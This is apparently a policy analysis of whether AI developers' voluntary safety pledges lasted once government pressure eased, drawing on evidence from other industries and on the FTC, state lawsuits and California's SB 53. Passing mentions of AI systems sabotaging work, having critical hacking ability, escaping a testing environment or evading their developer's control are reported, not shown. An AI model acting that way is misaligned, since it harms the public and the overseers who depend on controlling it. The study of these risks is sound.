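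Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

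This reverses the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its strict safeguards unless it found that a rival was being careless. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or that it is well ahead. Without that evidence it may proceed, and it will often lack the evidence because companies share little about their unreleased models.

Anthropic offered more openness in exchange. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only staff use. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of these goals: launching research projects on extreme security and finishing an internal report on data retention.

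Anthropic wrote the goals and judged its own progress. It must have outside experts review a Risk Report only if it has significantly redacted the report and the report covers a model that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team. When it introduced the policy, Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review. In late April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, the power to request a review.

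The April revisions also clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). But any company is free to do that, and the 2023 policy was valuable because it committed Anthropic to pausing in some circumstances.

The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the pause pledge Anthropic made at Seoul. The Seoul text allows changes that a company explains publicly, and Anthropic did explain its change. But if a public explanation is enough to release a company from the pledge, the pledge never restricted companies much.

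### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind changed its wording about two weeks after Trump revoked the order. Under its first framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In the February 2025 version, the company said it might put work on hold. It added that some safeguards bring society little benefit unless every developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later.

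There is less evidence about Meta. In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk threshold if the company could not reduce the danger. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the four companies that have since weakened or voided their pause pledges. KSL reported in October 2026 that Meta had recently updated its standards for training and releasing its most capable models.

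The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers on its panel accused the companies of "moving goalposts", which they argued had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The charge fits Anthropic and Google DeepMind well. It only partly fits OpenAI, which kept its rule on halting development but gave itself a way to relax its safeguards.

### Does it help if one company stops alone?

The companies' main defense is that a pause by one developer might make everyone less safe. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If the careful ones stopped, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

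This argument has some merit. If the most careful company stops for a year and its competitors do not, someone less careful will build the dangerous model anyway. But the argument assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals, and every company can believe that about itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all now made some of their safeguards depend on what others do. If each waits for the others, none of them will stop. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before it had been tested.

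Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change and became more positive after a closer look. They argue that Anthropic had three options:

- keep the pledge and actually pause, and fall behind
- keep the pledge but use the footnote to get out of it, which would tempt the company to understate the risk it was adding
- drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more

They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They add that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

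A strict pledge also puts staff under pressure to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, if admitting that it has would trigger a pause. Anthropic's record shows how much room there is for judgment. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and the detailed safety argument that went with it. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, keeping a promise it made when it launched the previous model.

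The case against dropping the pledge rests mostly on the consequences Anthropic would have faced for breaking it. Williams and Freund accept that breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny and possibly regulators, while a Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable danger won't cause the same alarm. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. The change still didn't worry them much, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They were more troubled that other companies might copy the retreat without being as open about it. They also think a company that believes only collective action will work should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

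The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Strictly speaking, Anthropic used a power it had always had to revise the policy. But it had let people believe the pledge was firmer, as Williams and Freund also point out, and it benefited from that belief.

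OpenAI has since provided some evidence on whether a company can stop alone. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had Critical hacking ability, the level at which its framework calls for a halt.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as the reasons.

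The halt was partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, and some Astra work went ahead in environments that met its new security standards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on August 18.

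Even so, a company stopped some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A leading developer can seemingly withstand a pause of a few weeks, and the companies' argument is mainly about much longer pauses. The episode is not evidence that pause pledges last without government pressure, because that pressure had returned by August.

Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a joint slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said the same. The Future of Life Institute notes that each offer depends on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders can verify. No company has offered to go first or defined what would start or end the pause.

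In September 2026, after an Anthropic engineer quit and called for a pause, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for a slowdown. KSL reported that some critics thought these public statements looked like a bid for favor with investors ahead of the companies' public listings and the midterm elections.

The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the February change and restore the credibility of its commitments, although the institute's index ranks the company first. A company that makes detailed promises is easier to accuse of breaking them than one like Mistral, which has never published a framework. If critics only go after companies that make detailed promises, others will learn to promise less. But Anthropic had built much of its reputation on promises like the one it withdrew, so it could hardly expect to avoid criticism.

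### Did the loss of pressure cause the retreat?

Anthropic provides the most direct evidence that it did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its new policy: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". The company had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would help to put safeguards in place across the industry. In its view, federal policy had instead moved toward competitiveness and growth.

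If this is accurate, government pressure mattered in an unexpected way. Anthropic says its pledge relied on governments eventually holding its rivals to similar rules, and that it stopped expecting them to. It does not say it relaxed the pledge because nobody would punish it. However, a company would rather blame politics than its own commercial interests, and according to thezvi, *The Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure.

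Competition intensified at the same time, so its effects are very hard to separate from those of politics. On January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and openly available model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model. Any American company that loosened its promises in the following months could have been reacting to either event.

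Models were also getting closer to the danger thresholds in companies' pledges. A pledge to pause doesn't constrain a company while the threshold is years away, but it does once a model gets close. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and Anthropic rewrote its policy before its models reached the policy's higher levels. Companies would probably have wanted to revise their pledges around then under any president.

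Some of the loosening also started too early for Trump's revocation to explain it. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute found that, beginning in 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

The government was pushing companies to loosen their rules on military use. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance within the United States. It lost the contract. So at least one company has kept its own limit under government pressure to drop it.

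The growth in frameworks is just as hard to credit to the companies' goodwill, because they were still under outside pressure. The Seoul deadline fell three weeks after the revocation, and Californian and European rules were on the way. Without any such pressure, the frameworks might have declined.

Wang and colleagues' scores are an almost ideal baseline for testing what happened to the other practices, because their cutoff fell less than three weeks before the revocation. Nobody has repeated the scoring. A repeat would show which disclosures lasted, but it would not cover promises to pause, the practice that weakened most, because the White House commitments never included one. It would also lack a comparison group, since federal pressure ended for every leading American company on the same day.

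## Do compliance processes outlast the pressure in other industries?

In most cases researchers have measured, people complied less with a rule or promise once the checking stopped. Hospital staff went back to washing their hands as rarely as before when managers switched off electronic monitoring, and pollution rose in industrial parts of the United States after the federal government relaxed enforcement in 2020. But employers that the federal government had required to recruit more Black workers kept doing so after the requirement ended. The most likely reason is that the employers had changed how they hired, while hospital staff had only made more effort while they were monitored.

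### Why companies regulate themselves

Companies may restrain themselves to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this. In the model, consumers who want a stricter law have to spend time and money organizing and lobbying for it, so they will do it only if the law would be worth more to them than the effort. Companies can prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that lobbying is no longer worthwhile.

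Suppose, as a simplified example, that a law would be worth 30 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 10. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 20, the law would add only 10, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. If the political climate then changes and a campaign has only a 50% chance of success, voluntary benefits worth 10 are enough, because the law would add 20 and the expected gain from campaigning is again only 10. The companies can therefore halve the benefits they provide without provoking a campaign.

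Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence of this behavior in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases when the threat of regulation rose, as measured by growth in conservation group membership. This measure is indirect, since companies may respond to local opinion for other reasons. The finding also covers only growing threats, and companies won't necessarily reverse their cuts when a threat fades. They are unlikely to remove cleaner equipment they have already installed, but they can stop paying extra for cleaner fuel the next month.

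Voluntary programs seem to reduce the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking tougher regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. If the same holds for AI, a promise that nearly all the leading developers sign will weaken support for a law more than a promise from one of them. Even so, the 2023 promises did not prevent Biden's executive order.

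Sociologists have a less flattering explanation, called symbolic adoption. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations often adopt formal policies because other people expect them to, whether or not the policies help. When a policy gets in the way of the work, the organization keeps it on paper, lets staff carry on as before and avoids inspections that would reveal this. For example, a company could set up a safety committee that meets every month but never delays a product.

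These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the pressure ends. If companies are heading off a law, their practices should be real while the threat lasts and weaken when it fades. If they adopted the policies for show, the documents may survive for years because they cost almost nothing to keep, even though daily practice never changed. Counting published policies therefore can't show whether a practice lasted or never existed.

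### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is probably the closest parallel to the AI commitments, because companies made public promises under pressure and faced no real penalty for breaking them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created the program in October 1989, after a decade in which the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The worst of several disasters in that decade was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

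The association made the program a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices, but the codes specified what companies should set up, not what they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. The Seoul commitments have the same weakness, since each AI company chooses its own risk thresholds.

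Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled no one for this in the program's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason enforcement was weak, because it limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

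In 2000 King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether a program like this can work. They thought it might, because chief executives could embarrass a laggard in a closed meeting, and companies could come to see pollution as their own problem and teach each other cheaper ways to reduce it. But a shared label can also act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike, so a polluter can join for the protection and do nothing.

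King and Lenox could check because US plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business that year.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation per year. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This second test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are cautious about whether the program did harm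 but more confident that it did no measurable good.

The industry as a whole, however, cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside the program and by about 2 among members. The industry-wide drop in emissions is therefore not evidence that the promises worked. Similarly, even if AI companies have become more careful since they signed their commitments, that alone would not show that the commitments were the reason.

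The negative result is open to doubt. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The statistical models explain only a small part of why some plants improved more than others. King and Lenox measured only toxic emissions, but the codes also covered accidents, worker safety and transport, where members may have done better.

King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry runs to police its own safety. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful. It had the support of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessments, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox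 concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and can see how each company performs.

Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recalls that a federal government report found the research had played a direct role in improving the program. This precedent is encouraging, but verifying a security program doesn't establish that members' emissions fell any faster. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry was becoming cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient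 production.

### Inspections and threats

Responsible Care had neither inspections nor penalties, so it can't show which matters more. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an EPA program that reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and fixed their own violations. The study examined which plants went on to improve.

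Plants were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel's explanation is that some managers want to obey the law for its own sake, and that regular inspections sustain this motive, whereas a direct threat turns the commitment into a way of getting rid of the regulator. Plants with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

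The White House obtained the AI commitments in 2023 by threatening new laws, but it sent nobody to inspect the companies. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that fewer threats and more inspections would have worked better. The comparison isn't exact, because the White House was threatening a future law for the whole industry, not a penalty for one company.

The finding about competitors may matter more, because the AI companies that tie their safeguards to their rivals' can't observe one another's internal practices. A company that knows an inspector also visits its rivals has less reason to fear that it is the only one paying for safety.

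### When the checking stops

Hospitals provide unusually detailed evidence of what happens when monitoring ends. Staff are supposed to clean their hands whenever they enter a patient's room, but they often do so less than half the time. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues studied 71 hospital units that gave caregivers electronic badges. The badges recorded when caregivers entered a room and whether they used the soap or sanitizer dispenser, and managers could see each person's results.

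The data cover more than 20 million occasions for hand washing at 42 hospitals over three and a half years. Hospital units started monitoring at different times, which let Staats and colleagues separate its effect from general trends such as a public health campaign. The share of occasions on which staff cleaned their hands rose from about 40% to about 55%, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). Units that already had better habits improved more.

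Some of the improvement faded even while the monitoring continued. Dispenser use peaked in the 20th month and was back to its first-month level after three years, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. That was still well above the level before the badges.

Some units then stopped using the badges but kept counting how often staff used the dispensers. Staats and colleagues found that hand washing fell below its starting rate. RFID Journal reported rates of about 46% before the badges and 44% after the hospitals removed them. The two-point difference is small, so the firmer conclusion is that the whole gain disappeared.

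Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suspects that monitoring had "crowded out" the staff's own motives. In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, she says that caregivers who once washed their hands for the patients' sake may have started doing it because they were being watched, and so had neither reason once the monitoring stopped. She adds that the team had no data to test this. Hospitals typically stopped the monitoring because the budget ran out, RFID Journal reports, and staff may have concluded that management no longer cared. The number of units that stopped was also small, at nine according to the researchers' conference abstract and twelve, across nine hospitals, according to RFID Journal.

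Inspections by people have a similar limit. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) used electronic records to compare hand washing with and without human auditors present. The auditors' presence increased hand washing, but the effect was short-lived. A hospital that relied on their reports would have overestimated how often its staff washed their hands at other times.

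On March 26, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the EPA relaxed enforcement nationwide, announcing that it would generally not seek penalties from companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of the pandemic. *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson, 2021) compared counties with many plants on the toxic emissions register to counties with fewer, before and after the announcement. Pollution rose by about 12% in the counties with more plants, relative to the others.

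The EPA had kept its limits on pollution while mainly relaxing the duty to measure and report it, and pollution rose within weeks. The pandemic complicates the result because factories and traffic were changing everywhere at the time. Comparing counties removes changes common to the whole country, but places with many plants may have kept working while others closed.

Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) examines a recurring pattern rather than a single unusual moment. Under the Clean Air Act, many American air monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Zou used daily satellite measurements to compare the air near these monitors when they were on and when they were off. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments were helping to time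 the reductions.

A gap of 1.6% is small, but it is an average over all sources of air pollution, including many that nobody could switch off for a day. It also appeared in a program with legal penalties and accurate monitors, under a law that did not change from one day to the next. Evasion was possible because everyone knew the monitoring schedule.

### When the practice stayed

Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) reports the opposite result, and it's at least as carefully done as the studies that found decline. Since the 1960s the US government had required companies with sizable federal contracts to make efforts to recruit and promote minority workers. The requirement began when an employer won a contract and could end when the contract did. Thousands of workplaces became subject to it and later left it, at different times, so Miller could follow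 each one before, during and after.

The data came from the reports on workforce makeup that larger employers filed with the government from 1978 to 2004. In the five years after a workplace first came under the duty, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. After the duty ended, the share kept growing at a similar pace.

Miller argues that part of the reason is that employers had improved how they judged applicants. Suppose a company has always hired through personal recommendations, which tend to bring in people like its existing employees. Under the duty it has to look further, so it pays for a proper personnel department and better ways of assessing strangers. If the contract is not renewed, the company has already spent that money, and the new methods still find good workers whom the old ones missed. Returning to personal recommendations would save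 little, and the company would miss those workers again.

These employers still faced other pressures. Laws against discrimination applied to them throughout, a company that had lost one federal contract might have hoped to win another, and larger employers still had to file reports showing the government whom they employed. These pressures may explain some of the persistence, but they don't easily explain why the share kept rising as fast as it had under the duty.

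Miller's employers paid to change a routine under pressure and then had their own reasons to keep it. Hand washing in the hospitals is different because nurses have to make the effort again at every door, and it takes their time, though the patient gets the benefit.

| Case | What stopped or paused | What happened | What continuing required | Who could see a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital hand washing | Badge monitoring | Whole gain lost | Effort at every door | Hospitals that still counted dispenser use |
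| EPA enforcement, 2020 | Penalties for missed monitoring and reporting | Pollution up about 12% in counties with more plants | Running costs | Anyone measuring the air independently |
| Air monitors | Measurement on five days in six | Air slightly worse on those days | Daily restraint | Researchers with satellite data |
| Federal contractors | Affirmative action duty | Black share kept rising | Little, once hiring methods had changed | The government, through workforce reports |

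Hand washing fell even though hospitals were still counting it and could see the decline. This information helps only if someone uses it to impose a penalty, and a hospital that had stopped paying for badges probably would not.

### Sustainability reports

Companies' environmental and social reports should soon offer a closer comparison with AI system cards, since outsiders can check whether either has been published. Governments have been withdrawing the requirement to publish these reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within weeks and stopped defending it in court a year later. In April 2025 the European Union postponed its new reporting requirement by two years for companies that had not yet started reporting. In December 2025 its negotiators agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees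 and more than €450 million in turnover.

Most of the companies that these changes released provide little evidence about persistence. The American rule never took effect, so no company reported under it, and the European companies whose duty was postponed hadn't reported under theirs either. Their plans may still be interesting, but a company that says in a survey that it will go on reporting hasn't committed itself to anything, and planning to report under a rule that never applied doesn't show a habit of reporting.

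Useful evidence would come from the European companies that published a report under the new rules in 2025 and then fell below the thresholds. If they keep publishing, and later reports contain as much as the first, their compliance processes may have outlasted the legal requirement. This would not be conclusive, because banks, investors and large customers ask for the same data, and the companies may be reporting to satisfy them instead.

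### What this suggests for AI companies

System cards need new work for every model, which makes them more like hand washing than like a better hiring process. But anyone can see on the day of a release that a card is missing, and in 2025 the people who noticed objected loudly enough that Google and xAI published cards afterwards. Cards will therefore probably survive at companies that care what researchers and journalists think of them. Companies could more easily let the contents get worse. A short card with flattering benchmarks would preserve the outward form of the practice and act as the kind of smoke screen that King and Lenox describe, because a careless company would appear to be doing the same as a careful one.

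Safety testing has some features that help it last and some that don't. A company that has hired a testing team and built the software has made an investment like those of Miller's employers, and repeating the tests on the next model is fairly cheap. The tests also help the company avoid being embarrassed by its product. But new abilities require new tests, and the main expense comes when a bad result delays a release. The company faces that expense again with every model, and outsiders can't see when it shortens a test or explains away a result.

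Zou's result is also a reason to be wary of tests that companies can anticipate. Government testers get access to an AI model at a known time shortly before its release, and the company knows roughly what they will look for. Even without cheating, a company could mislead the public by taking the most care with the version and the risks it expects outsiders to examine. Repeated checks of the released product at unpredictable times would be harder to prepare for. Reuters reporters did something like this when they tested Grok's image restrictions with their own photographs.

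Weight security should last best up to the level that serves the company's own interests. The weights are among its most valuable property, and once it has installed secure hardware and access controls, it has little reason to remove them. But defending against a hostile government's hackers costs far more and slows down the company's own researchers, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Anthropic has stopped promising this level of defense, which outsiders know because the company published the change. Satellites couldn't detect a company quietly giving more employees access to its weights.

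### Where the comparison is weak

The strongest evidence for both decline and persistence comes from cases where a real constraint ended. Federal contractors could lose their contracts, polluters could face fines, and hospital managers could see which nurses had not washed their hands. The White House commitments never carried a penalty, so the change of president in January 2025 removed less pressure on companies. Some companies had also been testing their models before anyone in government asked. A practice that a company began for its own reasons should outlast a change of president, so its survival would not be evidence that pressure leaves lasting habits.

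Another difficulty is that federal pressure on AI companies was low for only about sixteen months. Hand washing in the monitored hospitals was still improving after that long and declined only later, and Miller followed employers for years. Californian and European rules were also on the way throughout the period, so the AI companies were never as free from outside pressure as a hospital unit that had handed back its monitoring badges.

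The AI industry also has far fewer companies than the others. King and Lenox had about 1,500 companies to compare, while about a dozen AI developers account for most of the record, so one company's change of mind can alter the overall conclusion. Having few companies may help promises last, as it seems to have done in the nuclear industry, because each can watch the others and has a reputation to lose. But AI companies compete intensely with one another, which nuclear companies barely did.

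Finally, researchers in these studies could measure emissions in pounds and hand washing in dispenser uses, and they had figures from before the pressure began or after it ended. Nobody has an equivalent unit for how carefully a company tests a model. Without one, researchers could follow AI companies for years and still learn only which documents the companies kept publishing.

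## When can a voluntary promise be enforced by law?

Three kinds of law can now give legal force to an AI company's safety promises. Consumer protection agencies can sue a company that misleads its customers about safety. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. In the European Union, companies sign a voluntary code to show that they are obeying the AI Act, and violations of the Act can bring fines. To enforce these laws, regulators have mostly demanded information so far. By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have penalized an AI company for breaking a promise of the kind made at the White House or in Seoul.

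### How a pledge can become a deceptive claim

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce across the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained in a 1983 policy statement what it has to show to call a practice deceptive:

- a company made a claim, left out a fact or did something that conveyed a message
- the message was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably
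- the message was material, meaning it was likely to affect what customers chose or did

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or find a customer who believed the claim.

Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't require a company to promise anything, but a published promise is a claim, and a false claim can be illegal deception. The FTC has applied this reasoning to privacy policies since the late 1990s. It also brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, a program for handling Europeans' data. Those cases are probably the closest precedent for the AI pledges, because joining Safe Harbor was also voluntary.

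Suppose an AI company's website repeats its White House promise to red-team major releases, and the company then releases a major model without red-teaming it and leaves the page up. The FTC would first have to show that the page makes a claim about what the company does now. The company might argue that it meant the promise when it made it, since a promise isn't false just because someone later breaks it. The FTC could answer that the company was still using the page to describe its testing to customers on the day it skipped the test. The FTC's case would be weaker if the company had made the promise only to officials.

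Whether the page is likely to mislead depends on how specific it is. A statement that the company tests every major model for biological risks is either true or false, but courts usually don't treat a general boast like "We take safety seriously" as a factual claim. Many of the 2023 commitments are closer to the boast. For example, companies only promised to "work toward" sharing information. The company could also argue that the model fell outside the commitment, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

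Materiality may be the hardest part to prove. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, as are claims about health and safety. But the company could reply that nobody picks a chatbot because its developer guards the model weights well. A hospital or bank buying the model might care about this, but most of the people the promise protects are not customers. If someone stole a model and used it to attack a power grid, the victims would never have read the company's website.

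The ban on unfair practices fits that kind of harm better. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC can enforce this ban even if a company made no promise. It has done so against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data, so it could plausibly do the same to a company that failed to contain an AI agent.

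The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover money for customers. It can order the company to stop, and such orders typically last 20 years. A company that breaks its order faces fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. A safety pledge is therefore generally backed by the threat of fines only after the company has misled people once and accepted an order.

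### The FTC's demands and the states' lawsuits

A senior official told ABC News that the FTC inquiry confirmed on September 30, 2026, covers unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC has not said whether it has found a violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

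On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. A spokesperson confirmed this in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but most details come from an Axios report that relied on an unnamed source. The demands run to more than 50 pages each, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and the FTC intends to question senior executives under oath. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies among the subjects.

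That list covers both parts of a deception case, with marketing materials to show what a company told customers and records of safeguards and incidents to show what it did. Unlike outside testers, the FTC can compel a company to hand over internal records, so it could find out whether staff ran the tests the company advertised. The FTC normally keeps such material confidential, so the public may learn little unless it brings a case.

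It's unclear how far the FTC will go. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. But he also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as focused more on American leadership in the industry than on regulation.

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. On the day it sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own state court: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Some counts give nine because they include Florida, which had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1 (Faegre Drinker, *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration*).

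The eight states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled users about how well it had tested ChatGPT, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Of these claims, the one about testing is the closest to a broken safety promise. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

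The states want civil penalties and orders to stop OpenAI from making misleading claims about safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. State consumer laws often allow penalties for a first violation, which gives the states an advantage over the FTC. The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Courts may well refuse, because supervising research under a standard that scientists don't know how to measure would be far harder than ordering a company to take down a false advertisement.

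Attorneys general were also using consumer law in response to the Hugging Face break-in. In a letter published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) in August, several states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" testing environment was secure or isolated. If OpenAI had advertised the environment to customers as secure, the letter would describe a straightforward deception case. If the phrase appeared only in an account of what went wrong, the states would do better to argue that the testing was unfair.

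### Do these cases punish companies for being open?

Critics could fairly argue that this approach punishes disclosure. If one company promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises none and runs none, deception law exposes only the first to liability, even though it is more careful. The same problem arises with incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in itself, and an FTC demand, a California subpoena and references in several state complaints followed. A rival might conclude that it is better not to search its own logs for incidents.

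This objection is strong when a company makes an honest mistake about a detailed promise. It is weaker when a company keeps advertising a practice it has dropped, because it could have published a correction. Deception law prohibits a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, so the company can comply by changing either one. This protects honest companies, but it also lets a company legally abandon a safety practice as long as it tells people.

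Regulators can reduce the problem by treating a company more leniently if it reports its own failure, as the federal environmental program that Short and Toffel studied did for industrial plants. Staying silent can also be legally risky, since leaving out an important fact can be deceptive if it makes the rest of a company's message misleading. The more direct solution is to require every large company to publish, as California now does.

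### What California's SB 53 makes binding

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first state law written specifically for the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It lets the state enforce a company's own safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

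Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

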